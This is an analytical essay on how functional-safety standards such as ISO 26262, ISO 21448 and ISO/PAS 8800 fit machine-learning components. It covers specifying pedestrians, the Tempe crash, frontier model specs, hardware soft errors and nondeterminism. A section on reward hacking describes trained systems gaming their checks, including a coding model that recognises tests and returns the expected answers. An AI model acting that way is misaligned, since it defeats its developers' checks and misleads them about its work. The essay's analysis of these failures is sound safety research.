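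Aviation regulators have responded by changing what has to be traced. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants developers to document the path from the raw data through the training runs to the installed model. This would help an accident investigator find out which images went into a particular version. But unlike the links in DO-178C, it doesn't show which requirement each part serves. The FAA has proposed measuring a model's precision by how closely its outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data. It also defines intended behaviour as whatever the model outputs inside its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Taken literally, this makes failing to detect a hand in normal factory lighting intended behaviour, and only the separate limits on error would rule it out.

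### Trying to specify a pedestrian

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) shows the difficulty of writing "detect all pedestrians" as a requirement. A complete specification allows exactly one output for every legal input, so it has to determine whether each image contains a pedestrian.

A specification might define a pedestrian as something with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, in a standing posture. That may seem enough, and almost anything that fits is a pedestrian, although a mannequin in a shop window fits too. But the definition excludes someone in a wheelchair, someone with one arm, and someone whose head is hidden behind another object. An engineer can add a clause for wheelchairs, then others for people on crutches, crouching to tie a shoe, carrying mattresses or pushing bicycles. Each clause is easy to write,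 but the engineer can never show that the list is complete.

A specification can also start with a condition that every pedestrian must meet. Salay and Czarnecki suggest being less than 8 feet tall (9 feet in the 2017 paper). This rules out lamp posts but leaves dogs, litter bins and most of the other things on a pavement.

The clauses are not testable either. To check whether an image contains two legs and a torso, a tester needs a rule for finding them among the pixels, and "leg" is no easier to define than "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Asking people to mark the legs would help, but then the specification consists of human judgements about examples, as the training set does. A percentage does not solve the problem, because a tester can measure whether a network finds 99.9% of pedestrians only in a particular set of images, after somebody has decided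 which show pedestrians.

Some useful requirements avoid the definition altogether. If *F* is the network's answer, *I* an image and *g* a change that should make no difference, such as moving everything one pixel to the right or adding snow, then the requirement is

*F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*)

A tester can check this on any number of images without knowing what a pedestrian is. However, a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image passes all such tests. Such partial specifications catch errors, but they cannot replace a statement of what the network should detect.

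### Measuring an object instead of naming it

The row of Annex A in TR 5469 that raises the wheelchair problem also contains a counterexample. Two standards for protective sensors, IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1, define a function for detecting people that developers can break down into software functions and trace. A requirement might be that a certain number of pixels or measurement samples return a value within a stated tolerance, and it applies whether the sensor's software is programmed or trained. Light curtains have long relied on the same idea, with tests that use an opaque rod of a given diameter so that nobody has to define what counts as a finger.

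This substitution works when the machine can safely treat everything that meets the measurement as a person. If the press stops for a dropped spanner, the factory loses a few seconds. Salay and Czarnecki make the same substitution for cars with "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which can be specified precisely and programmed with radar or laser sensors. They propose a rule that developers must program whatever they can specify completely and may use machine learning only for the rest. This would have excluded Collins's network, which replaced an existing algorithm. Every learned component the rule allowed would be one whose required behaviour could not be completely specified in advance.

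For a car in traffic, though, the substitution only partly works. Braking hard for every plastic bag would cause rear-end collisions. The car also has to predict where things are going, which depends on whether they are pedestrians, bicycles or parked vans. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, where it matters which of them is a person.

### How much of ISO 26262 needs a specification

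The 2017 analysis by Salay and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, since it examined the 2011 first edition of ISO 26262, long before ISO/PAS 8800. They found that about 40% of the 34 techniques for individual software units did not apply to learned components at all, including the rule against using the same variable name for more than one thing. They suggested that the standard should state the purpose of each technique, such as making the software easier to understand, so that developers could find another way to achieve it.

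That count did not distinguish techniques that fail because nobody can read a network from those that fail because there is no specification. Salay and Czarnecki separated the two a year later. They gave each verification or testing method a weight of 1 if ISO 26262 recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, and calculated how much of the total weight remained usable, averaged over the four ASILs:

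| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

The weights reflect a committee's recommendations, not how many faults each method finds, so the exact figures matter little. But the difference in the last column is large, because a tester can test a component nobody understands as long as there is some way to determine the right answer. Research that makes networks easier to understand would therefore not restore the tests that depend on a specification.

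Salay and Czarnecki proposed requiring developers to write the strongest partial specification of the behaviour that they can, along with a specification of the data sets. A reviewer would then check that the two together cover the possible inputs adequately.

### An incomplete specification as a hazard

Unlike ISO 26262, ISO 21448 treats a gap in the specification as a possible cause of harm. It distinguishes specification insufficiencies, where the developers did not adequately define safe behaviour for some situation, from performance insufficiencies, where the system is not good enough at doing what they defined, for example because a camera cannot cope with glare. Either can remain harmless until some circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, exposes it. Developers are supposed to find as many of these conditions as they can, make the car safe in them, and show that the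 risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, describes this model as the basis of ISO/PAS 8800, which was still in development at the time. The paper expresses the goal as a contract between the learned component and the rest of the car. In simplified form, the component is acceptably safe if

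P( *G* holds for input *x*, given that *A* holds for *x* ) ≥ 1 − *ε*

*A* is the set of assumptions about the operating conditions and the rest of the system. *G* is what the component guarantees in those conditions, such as locating hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. *ε* is the failure rate people are prepared to accept.

The contract is a real improvement because it allows for errors and no longer assumes a complete description of the behaviour, with a rule for every input. But it does need an adequate description of the world in which the behaviour takes place. Somebody still has to decide what a hazardous object is before anyone can check *G*, and has to describe the conditions in *A*, which may also change after release. The probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs on the road, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can fully know this for something as complex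 as autonomous driving.

The same shift occurs in specifications of data. TR 5469 recommends deriving the data from the hazard analysis, so that every dangerous scenario has corresponding examples with all reasonable variations. Suppose a carmaker describes its images by ten attributes, such as weather, light, clothing and posture, with four possible values each. That gives 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, which is too many to collect. For medium requirements, an annex therefore suggests pairwise coverage, where every two values of different attributes must appear together at least once. There are 45 pairs of attributes with 16 combinations each, or 720 in all, and a few dozen well-chosen images could cover them. A carmaker would collect far more, but if nobody listed "pushing a bicycle" as a posture, coverage can reach 100% without a single image of it.

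TR 5469 also allows developers to derive the boundary of the operational domain from example data. This is a problem because the same data will then appear to cover the domain it was used to define.

The add-on standards have replaced the demand for a complete specification of behaviour with one for a data specification, which developers can produce and check. However, they still assume that the list of attributes and the operational design domain are complete. ISO 21448 at least restates the assumption, because it names an insufficient specification as a source of harm and makes developers look for one. TR 5469 restates the assumption in its main text but carries it over in the rows of Annex A that simply call traceability "applicable".

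### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's automated driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres away, and had tracked her until the car hit her.

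It never classified her as a pedestrian. It was not designed to allow for people crossing where there was no crosswalk, and it kept changing her classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". The system predicted an object's path partly from its class. It assumed that a vehicle in the next lane would probably stay there, and that anything classified as "other" was stationary. Each time the class changed, the system stopped using its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily into the car's path. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the car was still travelling at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h) when it hit her.

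The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and named Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing factor. The crash shows how little a test against the specification can reveal about a situation the specification omits. It does not show that a learned component fails where a programmed one would have succeeded, because leaving out pedestrians away from crosswalks was also a design decision. A requirement to recognise pedestrians at crosswalks could have been traced to the software, and the software could have passed every test derived from it. The car would also have met a requirement to detect obstacles, since it detected this one in good time. In the terms of ISO 21448, which ISO first published in provisional form the year after the crash, the omission of people crossing elsewhere was a specification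 insufficiency, and a woman wheeling a bicycle across the road was the triggering condition.

### Written specifications for frontier models

Developers of frontier models write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of companies that build products on the model, and those above the user's. It also sets out principles, default behaviours and worked examples. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes the character and values the company wants them to have, and relies more on judgement than on detailed rules. Both documents also influence training, for instance when another model scores answers by how well they follow the principles. This makes them closer to a conventional requirement than anything a carmaker has for recognising pedestrians.

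Model specs are not derived from a complete list of hazards, since nobody has one for a general-purpose model, and their principles can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts systematically. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%.

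Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the only detailed public specification at the time. Three models from different companies acted as judges, and an answer failed if most of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five OpenAI models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues think this points to faults in the document, because if five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no compliant answer. In some scenarios, for example,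 helping with possibly dangerous research breaks the safety rules, while refusing breaks the principle of assuming good intentions.

They also found gaps in the specification. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered no alternative, but the judges found all the answers equally compliant.

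The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary use, and hard questions could make models both disagree and fail even if the specification were clear. The percentages also depend on the judges. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one objection is enough for an answer to fail, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. But this disagreement is also evidence that the specification can be read in more than one way. When a home-school science curriculum left out evolution, one judge accepted it because everything in it was true, while another rejected it because of the omission. An assessor verifying a model against the Model Spec would face the same choice.

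Both companies have since revised their documents, and Anthropic accepts in its constitution that the text is incomplete and may need interpretation. OpenAI has published tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, and researchers are trying to automate the search for contradictions, as in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026). So developers have restated the assumption for frontier models too.

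*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that where principles conflict or leave a question open, the training algorithms and the people who rate answers have to settle the matter. In DO-178C's terms, each such decision is a derived requirement. An aircraft software developer would have to write it down and send it to the safety assessors, but here it may exist only as a pattern in the ratings.

Tracing from documents to tests is also at an early stage. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) treats the safety claims in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as specifications. System cards are developers' reports on a model's abilities, risks and test results. The paper identifies 56 claims in three areas of safety. Only 29 could be tested by prompting the models, because most of the others concerned internal safeguards or evaluations that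 outsiders cannot repeat. SORRY-Bench, a widely used set of harmful requests, had at least one relevant prompt for 17 of the 29.

Some of those links are open to dispute. The researchers matched a request for racial slurs with a claim that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", but Anthropic made that claim about one question-answering test. A system card also describes a model that already exists, so although the description can be wrong, it cannot serve as the requirement the model was built to meet.

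### Reward hacking

Gaps in a specification become more serious when training rewards a model for finding them. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, even when the model gets its score in a way the designers did not want, which is called reward hacking. TR 5469 gives the example of a security camera that is rewarded for detecting people. It can score very well by following one person around while missing whatever happens elsewhere. In an example from Salay and colleagues, a car that loses points for driving too close to other vehicles learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers how close it is.

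A programmer who notices a gap in a specification will usually ask about it or fill it with common sense, but training does neither. If one possible strategy in a million exploits the gap, random tests will almost never find it, but training may, because it keeps whatever scores best. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests can write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. If the score comes from a model that compares answers with a written specification, training can similarly exploit any point the specification leaves to interpretation.

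TR 5469 suggests having an independent system check whether the reward was really earned, or training the reward function separately on the desired outcome. Either can help, but the checking system also needs a description of what the designers wanted, and that description can be incomplete too.

Salay and colleagues thought ISO 26262 could already deal with reward hacking, because engineers can trace it to a fault in the reward function. This is convincing for the car, because the engineers know what behaviour they intended and can add a penalty for losing sight of other vehicles. It is less convincing for a model meant to be helpful and objective, because nobody knows the correct formula for either quality. When such a model gets a high score in an unwanted way, it has done what the formula required. Under IEC 61508's definition, it has failed only if another document specifies what it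 should have done instead.

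## The assumption that failures are either random hardware faults or design faults

The base standards classify every failure as either a random hardware failure, for which engineers calculate a rate, or a systematic failure, which engineers try to prevent by following a development process.

### What each half of the split provides

ISO 26262 allows a function at ASIL D, its strictest level, fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour. For a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year, that limit is about three failures a year. Engineers can divide the limit among components. A team designing an automatic steering system might allow 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour each for the sensors, the processor and the motor. If the processor's rate turns out to be 3 × 10⁻⁸, the team can add a self-test that catches nine out of ten of its dangerous failures in time, which reduces the rate to the allowed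 3 × 10⁻⁹.

This arithmetic works because chips of one type fail at a fairly steady rate, chips in different cars fail on different days, and a self-test can usually detect a broken chip.

The failure-rate budget includes nothing for software, so a team that has followed the process for ASIL D in effect assigns its code a failure rate of zero. This has some justification, because a programmer can remove a software fault instead of budgeting for it. Once someone corrects a mistyped comparison, for example, that failure never happens again in any updated copy.

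TR 5469 explains the division historically. When safety functions consisted only of hardware, engineers concentrated on random failures. As software took over more of these functions, they turned to systematic failures. TR 5469 keeps the division for AI and predicts that learned components will need extra work on systematic failures.

### Why a learned component's errors fit neither half

If the network behind the camera over the press misses a hand in an image, it will normally miss it again in the same image, and so will every other copy. The weights have not worn out, and the cause was present at delivery. This looks like a systematic failure. An assessor can also apply the formal definition, under which only a change to the design or the process removes the failure, because retraining is such a change.

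The process for systematic failures is meant to remove every known error, but the engineers who deliver the network know from their test images that it is wrong, say, once in 1,000 images. They deliver it anyway, because retraining might correct some of these errors and introduce others, and in practice never removes them all. Entering a failure rate of zero for the network would therefore be false.

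The alternative is to treat the errors as random and count them. TR 5469 suggests something close to this in its passage on statistical evaluation. Analysts would treat the network as a probabilistic model and estimate, with a stated confidence, an upper bound on its error rate for a given mix of inputs.

A network's error rate is hard to state because it depends on the mix of inputs. Two presses with the same network can have quite different error rates if the operators of one wear dark gloves. A relay's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, but its manufacturer can state the rate for a given temperature and electrical load, and nobody has a comparable scale for gloves. Errors also cluster across a fleet, so on a foggy morning every car in a city that uses the same network may have trouble in the same hour. A self-test does not detect the problem, because the camera, the processor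 and the code are all working.

TR 5469 also suggests including more of the rare but serious events in the data, so that their share reflects their risk rather than their frequency. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but an error rate measured on such data doesn't apply to normal use until someone reweights the events to their real frequency.

Ordinary software bugs can also have failure rates that depend on the inputs. A mistyped comparison, for example, may fail only when two values are equal. The software half of the split was therefore always a simplification. But such a bug has one cause and one condition, and a programmer who knows both can remove it. A network's errors come from the combined effect of perhaps millions of weights, and nobody can list the images that trigger them. Treating the failure rate as zero was tolerable when people expected to remove the errors, but it is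 not tolerable for a network, whose errors they expect to remain.

The committee seems to have noticed the gap, since TR 5469 mentions "additional types of failure and errors specific to AI technology". But the report doesn't define these types, and its discussion of training goes back to systematic and random errors. It therefore keeps the assumption that every failure is one or the other.

### Output insufficiencies

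ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds output insufficiencies to the two usual categories of failure. Its scope covers undesired behaviour of a vehicle that results from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of the vehicle's AI elements. An output insufficiency is an output that is not good enough for safety, even though no part has broken and nobody has made an identifiable mistake. The concept applies ISO 21448's idea of a performance insufficiency to the output of a learned component.

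With this category, a developer can no longer finish the analysis by showing that the hardware works and that the team followed the process. The developer also has to consider how often the component will be wrong even when both are true, and what happens when it is. A component with a known error rate can still be acceptable if the remaining risk is low enough. ISO/PAS 8800 thus replaces the assumption more clearly than any other add-on standard discussed so far.

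Random hardware faults came with a numerical target, but ISO sets none for output insufficiencies in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. The aim there is a convincing claim that there is no "unreasonable risk". The acceptance criteria in ISO 21448 are principles that each carmaker has to turn into targets for its own product. One is that the new system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces, or as a competent driver. Another is that the risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

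*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) uses one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of such a target. At 100 km/h this is 10⁻⁴ per hour, or 10,000 times the hardware limit for ASIL D. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the example concerns a function with a driver in charge and no ASIL, but they show how different the two kinds of target are. A chip has to meet a figure from a published standard, while the network running on it may only have to meet one the carmaker worked out itself. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, so the committee could say more about how to choose the network's target.

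### From missed frames to failures per hour

Even if the target is set per hour, a developer has to convert the network's errors into the same unit. Suppose a car's detector processes 30 frames a second (108,000 an hour) and misses a pedestrian in 1 frame out of 1,000, or about 108 times an hour. A single miss does no harm, because the next frame arrives a thirtieth of a second later, so suppose the hazard arises only if the detector misses the pedestrian in five frames in a row.

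If each miss is independent of the others, like a throw of dice, the chance that any five given frames are all misses is (1/1,000)⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. There are about 108,000 places in an hour where such a run could start, so the rate is

108,000 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about a hundred times better than ASIL D requires of hardware.

But successive frames are nearly identical. Whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame, such as glare or a lamp post, is usually still there in the next. If only 1 miss in 100 persists for five frames, the rate is

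108 / 100 ≈ 1 per hour

The detector and its score on separate test images are the same, but the result is ten billion times worse.

The misses don't even have to cause each other. Suppose they are independent from frame to frame but all occur in the 1% of driving time with the worst visibility, when the detector misses one frame in ten. The average is still 1 in 1,000. In those conditions, the chance of five misses in a row is (1/10)⁵, and about 1,080 frames an hour fall into them on average:

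| How the misses occur | Runs of five misses per hour |
|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate all the time | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Independently, but only in the worst 1% of conditions | about 10⁻² |
| 1 in 100 persists for five frames | about 1 |

To get below 10⁻⁸ per hour with 108 misses an hour, the developer would have to show that fewer than one miss in about 11 billion persists.

Most of what the example leaves out would make the car look safer. No pedestrian is in view most of the time. Five missed frames last a sixth of a second, and the 2.3 metres a car travels in that time at 50 km/h hardly matter if the pedestrian is 80 metres away. Tracking software can estimate a pedestrian's position during a short gap, and a radar or the driver may notice what the camera missed. To reach the ASIL D figure, all the other protection together would have to deal with all but one in 100 million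 of the hourly runs of missed frames. The example also ignores false alarms and treats both error rates as known, when in practice they would have to come from testing. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to the safety of any actual car, but it does show that an error rate per frame cannot go into a failure budget without evidence of how errors cluster.

### A hazard in a component that needs no safety measures

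Some learned components are never assigned a budget. Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the driver or others can avoid the harm). A table converts the three ratings into an ASIL or into "QM", for quality management. QM means the carmaker's ordinary quality procedures are enough and ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements.

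Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm examine a QM function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The driver must still watch the road and remains responsible. A perception system with learned components helps determine whether the car is on a suitable road. Suppose the car is on an ordinary road near a motorway, and the system wrongly places it on the motorway. The function offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then follows a miscalculated path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

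In the ISO 26262 analysis, the team rated severity as S2 (severe injuries, but survival is probable), exposure as E2 (low) and controllability as C2 (normally controllable), a combination that the table classifies as QM. The team noted that the driver is responsible for using the function only where it is suitable. They then analysed the same event under ISO 21448, with the same ratings for severity and controllability. Under that standard, the developer has to evaluate the remaining risk if an event can injure someone and is not always easy to control, even when exposure is low. The team traced one possible cause to something the network had failed to learn, which is neither a broken part nor a programming error.

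The QM rating also depends heavily on the exposure judgement. The same table gives ASIL A for medium exposure and ASIL B for high exposure. Roads beside motorways are common enough that another team could well have chosen a higher rating.

Abbaspour and colleagues argue entirely from analysis. They did not measure how often such a system misplaces a car, and they assumed for the example that the remaining risk was too high. They show that a component rated QM can still create a hazard, but not that this has happened in a car on the road. The possibility is enough to refute the belief they set out to challenge, that QM components need no analysis under ISO 21448.

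They propose, among other remedies, requiring the system to confirm the car's location by several independent kinds of sensing. They also list numerical requirements as a proof of concept, and these raise the problem of the missed frames again. The system must be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours, and must compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, there are 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. The two limits differ by a factor of 1,800 unless "one false classification" means a whole run of wrong answers.

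Even the stricter limit allows one error per 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. To meet the example target of one undesired event per million kilometres, 999 out of 1,000 such errors would have to be harmless.

### Bit flips in the chip that runs the network

The category of random hardware faults seems easier to apply to a network than the category of design faults, since the network runs on ordinary chips that have failure rates. But those rates are useful only if engineers know how chip failures affect the network.

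A soft error is a temporary fault in which a stray particle or voltage disturbance flips a bit without damaging the chip. According to TR 5469, deep neural networks are not very vulnerable to soft errors. The committee cites two papers for this, from 2017 and 2019, before large language models came into wide use. A plausible reason is that a network adds up thousands of products at every step, so a small change in one usually makes no difference. However, in its discussion of manipulated inputs, the committee warns that hardware failures could noticeably shift a model's output.

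Researchers have since tested language models by deliberately flipping bits. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, ran six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. They ran each model 4,000 times with one to eight flipped bits. A single flip caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%.

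Most of these failures were crashes. For the press, a crash is the better outcome, as long as a separate circuit detects it and cuts the power. The rate of silent errors depended strongly on which bit flipped. A flip in a number's least significant bits silently changed the output in fewer than 1% of runs, while a flip in the bit that most affects the number's size did so in up to about 24% of runs for two of the model families. In one case the researchers traced, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

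In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per trial in three models with about 4 to 9 billion weights and tested them on 13 tasks. Accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 5.01 points on tasks such as writing code. A flip in one of the last three or four blocks of layers did more harm than a flip in an earlier block, because fewer layers remained to smooth it out. Flips in stored weights harmed long answers more than flips in a single calculation did, because a wrong weight affects every later word. One model sometimes switched from English to Chinese. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) covers several simultaneous flips in a chip's memory, which it attributes to radiation, voltage noise and ageing. These flips can make the text incoherent or gradually change its meaning.

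These results don't flatly contradict TR 5469, since a single flip usually does nothing. But a safety engineer needs a number, not just the word "low". Suppose uncorrected flips reach a network once in a million hours, and 1 in 20 causes a dangerous wrong answer. The result is 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, five times the limit for ASIL D. The real figures depend on the chip. Many chips have memory that corrects single flips, but Huang and colleagues point out that not all GPUs or on-chip memories have full protection.

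Results from language models of this size also may not apply to pedestrian detectors or frontier models. A carmaker would have to flip bits in its own network, on its own chip, to find out how vulnerable the network is. TR 5469 suggests such tests, which are more useful than its general reassurance.

### Silent data corruption in training

A chip can also have a lasting defect that makes it return wrong results without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. *ReaLM* (2025), which proposes a way to protect language models while they run, excludes lasting faults on the grounds that they are relatively easy to detect, and memory faults because error-correcting codes deal with them. The records of companies that train large models give less reason for confidence in these assumptions.

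*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from two of these companies. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training to silent corruption, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. Meta used about 16,000 GPUs, so the six interruptions occurred in about 21 million GPU-hours, a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per GPU per hour. That rate would fall in the SIL 2 band if every event were dangerous, but it includes only corruption that interrupted the job and that engineers traced to its cause.

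Ma and colleagues studied such faults on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for computing wrong results. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using a compiler that made healthy machines produce identical results. During training from scratch, the error scores on the faulty machines were nearly identical to those on the healthy one, but the weights gradually diverged from the healthy machine's. On one machine, no difference appeared until step 450.

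The team also used the machines to train an existing model further on six question-answering tasks. Most of the resulting models did about as well as those from the healthy machine, and their answers differed no more than they would have from shuffling the training data differently. The one severe exception was a model whose error jumped suddenly near the end of training on one task, leaving it with zero accuracy, compared with 91% for the model from the healthy machine.

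*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated lasting defects in a GPU to collect realistic patterns of wrong results, then inserted these patterns into 7,664 complete training runs, with one faulty GPU among 16. Depending on the number format and the model, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with a normal score for predicting text. The rest crashed or produced a worse model. With the most compact number format, nearly all the damaged runs of the smaller model crashed, which made the damage obvious. With another format, 11% of the smaller model's runs finished with a changed score, usually a worse one.

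Some models that predicted text as well as the fault-free ones did worse on reading and reasoning tests, so developers who watch only the error score during training can miss damage. The models had only 124 million or 355 million weights, so the percentages may not hold for frontier models.

Several groups are working on defences. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) looked for suspicious weight updates and repeated the latest training step when they found one. This largely prevented the damage in experiments with models of up to 1.3 billion weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports bringing training results close to those of fault-free runs, and lists other approaches, such as checking selected calculations or running them twice. Checksums on the calculations are another option, and TR 5469 lists methods of this kind among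 its forms of redundancy for neural networks. But checksums did not reliably detect the corruption when Ma and colleagues tried them on the faulty machines.

### How one faulty chip affects every copy

A random hardware fault in a car affects only that car, but one that occurs during training can become a design fault in every car that uses the finished network. If a defective GPU returns the wrong result for a multiplication, the training program uses that result to calculate how to change the weights, and every later step builds on the changed weights. When training ends, the manufacturer copies the weights into a million cars. Any resulting error is the same in every copy, and neither repairing the GPU nor replacing a car's processor will remove it.

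The same could happen to conventional software if a programmer compiled it on a defective computer, but the programmer could compile the source code again on another machine and compare the two results bit by bit. A trained model is harder to check because there is no list of correct weights to compare its weights with. Repeating a large training run is expensive, and two healthy runs often differ slightly, which is why Ma and colleagues needed a special compiler.

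A hardware fault during training matters less to a developer who relies on testing the finished network, because the tests apply however the weights were produced. For that developer, the fault is one more source of output insufficiencies, and Ma and colleagues usually found only small differences, which supports this view. The fault matters more to anyone who relies on the development process, as the software half of the split requires. The records may describe the data, the program and the settings correctly even though the fault changed the calculation that produced the weights.

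The standards barely cover hardware faults that occur during training. The lists of hardware faults in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are for the equipment that performs the safety function. ISO/PAS 8800 covers hardware errors only in AI elements in the vehicle, which excludes training clusters. In IEC's draft of IEC 61508-1, the note on SILs for AI hardware covers hardware "used to execute or implement" algorithms. A reader could stretch "implement" to include training, but SIL failure rates measure how often a safety function fails in use, so they don't capture how often a data-centre computer makes a calculation error.

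TR 5469 comes closest. The committee acknowledges that random errors can occur during training and that hardware failures can disturb a model's parameters, and it wants developers to consider how to limit training errors. It also suggests analyzing step by step what could go wrong in training, mainly to find bias and limitations in the model. Its concern about training on rented computers is mostly about tampering. Annex A notes that certified software is available for running the finished model, but that certified tools are difficult to use for training because developers rely on off-the-shelf software. None of this requires a developer to check whether the training hardware calculated correctly.

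Developers of frontier models know more about silent corruption than most manufacturers of safety equipment, since they run the largest clusters. Google used standby machines to scan for it while training Gemini. But the figures from Meta and Google count events during training and don't measure how often corruption survives in a finished model. A developer who presents test results for such a model without addressing whether corruption survived still assumes that the hardware did what the training program specified.

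## The assumption that software is repeatable and tests can cover it

A tester can try only a tiny share of the inputs a safety system will receive. The base standards still accept test results as evidence about the untested inputs, because a few well-chosen tests of conventional software can represent many others. Critics who doubt that this works for AI often say that AI isn't deterministic. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), for example, contrasts AI's "non-deterministic characteristics" with the deterministic behaviour that aviation standards assume.

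"Deterministic" runs together three claims, and different techniques in the base standards depend on each of them:

| Claim | Meaning | Techniques that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same input always gives the same output | Rerunning old tests after a change; reproducing a failure |
| Continuity | Nearby inputs give similar outputs, except at known limits | Equivalence classes; boundary-value tests |
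| Correspondence | The structure of the code mirrors the structure of the task | Measures of how much of the code the tests have exercised |

### Repeatability of a trained network

A trained network is usually repeatable. Once engineers fix its weights, it is a long formula that gives the same output every time it receives the same input. TR 5469 likewise notes that AI models are often deterministic even though their outputs seem probabilistic.

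Learned components seem unrepeatable because the same input hardly ever occurs twice. If the lamp over a press flickers or a worker's glove moves a millimetre, a network that detects hands may output "hand" for one image and "no hand" for the next. If engineers store both images and run them again, they will get the same two outputs, so they can replay the images from an accident and see what the network computed.

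The objection therefore applies to systems that keep learning, but not to a fixed network. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes a modified F-15 fighter on which NASA tested neural networks that adapted the flight controls, for instance to cope with battle damage. If a network adapts in flight, the same stick movement can produce a different command an hour later. TR 5469 mostly avoids this problem by assuming that learning ends before installation.

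Training is also less repeatable than running the finished network. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different network even from the same data. An engineer who retrains a network therefore has to run all the tests again.

### How serving breaks repeatability

Language models that a company runs for many users at once are less repeatable than a network in a car, partly by design. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible token, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

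The reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits of every number and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of products at every step, so the order of addition changes the last digits of the result.

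*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) shows that the variation in a language model's answers to the same prompt comes mainly from batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had blamed the chips, whose processors work in parallel and may finish in any order, but multiplying the same two large matrices on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

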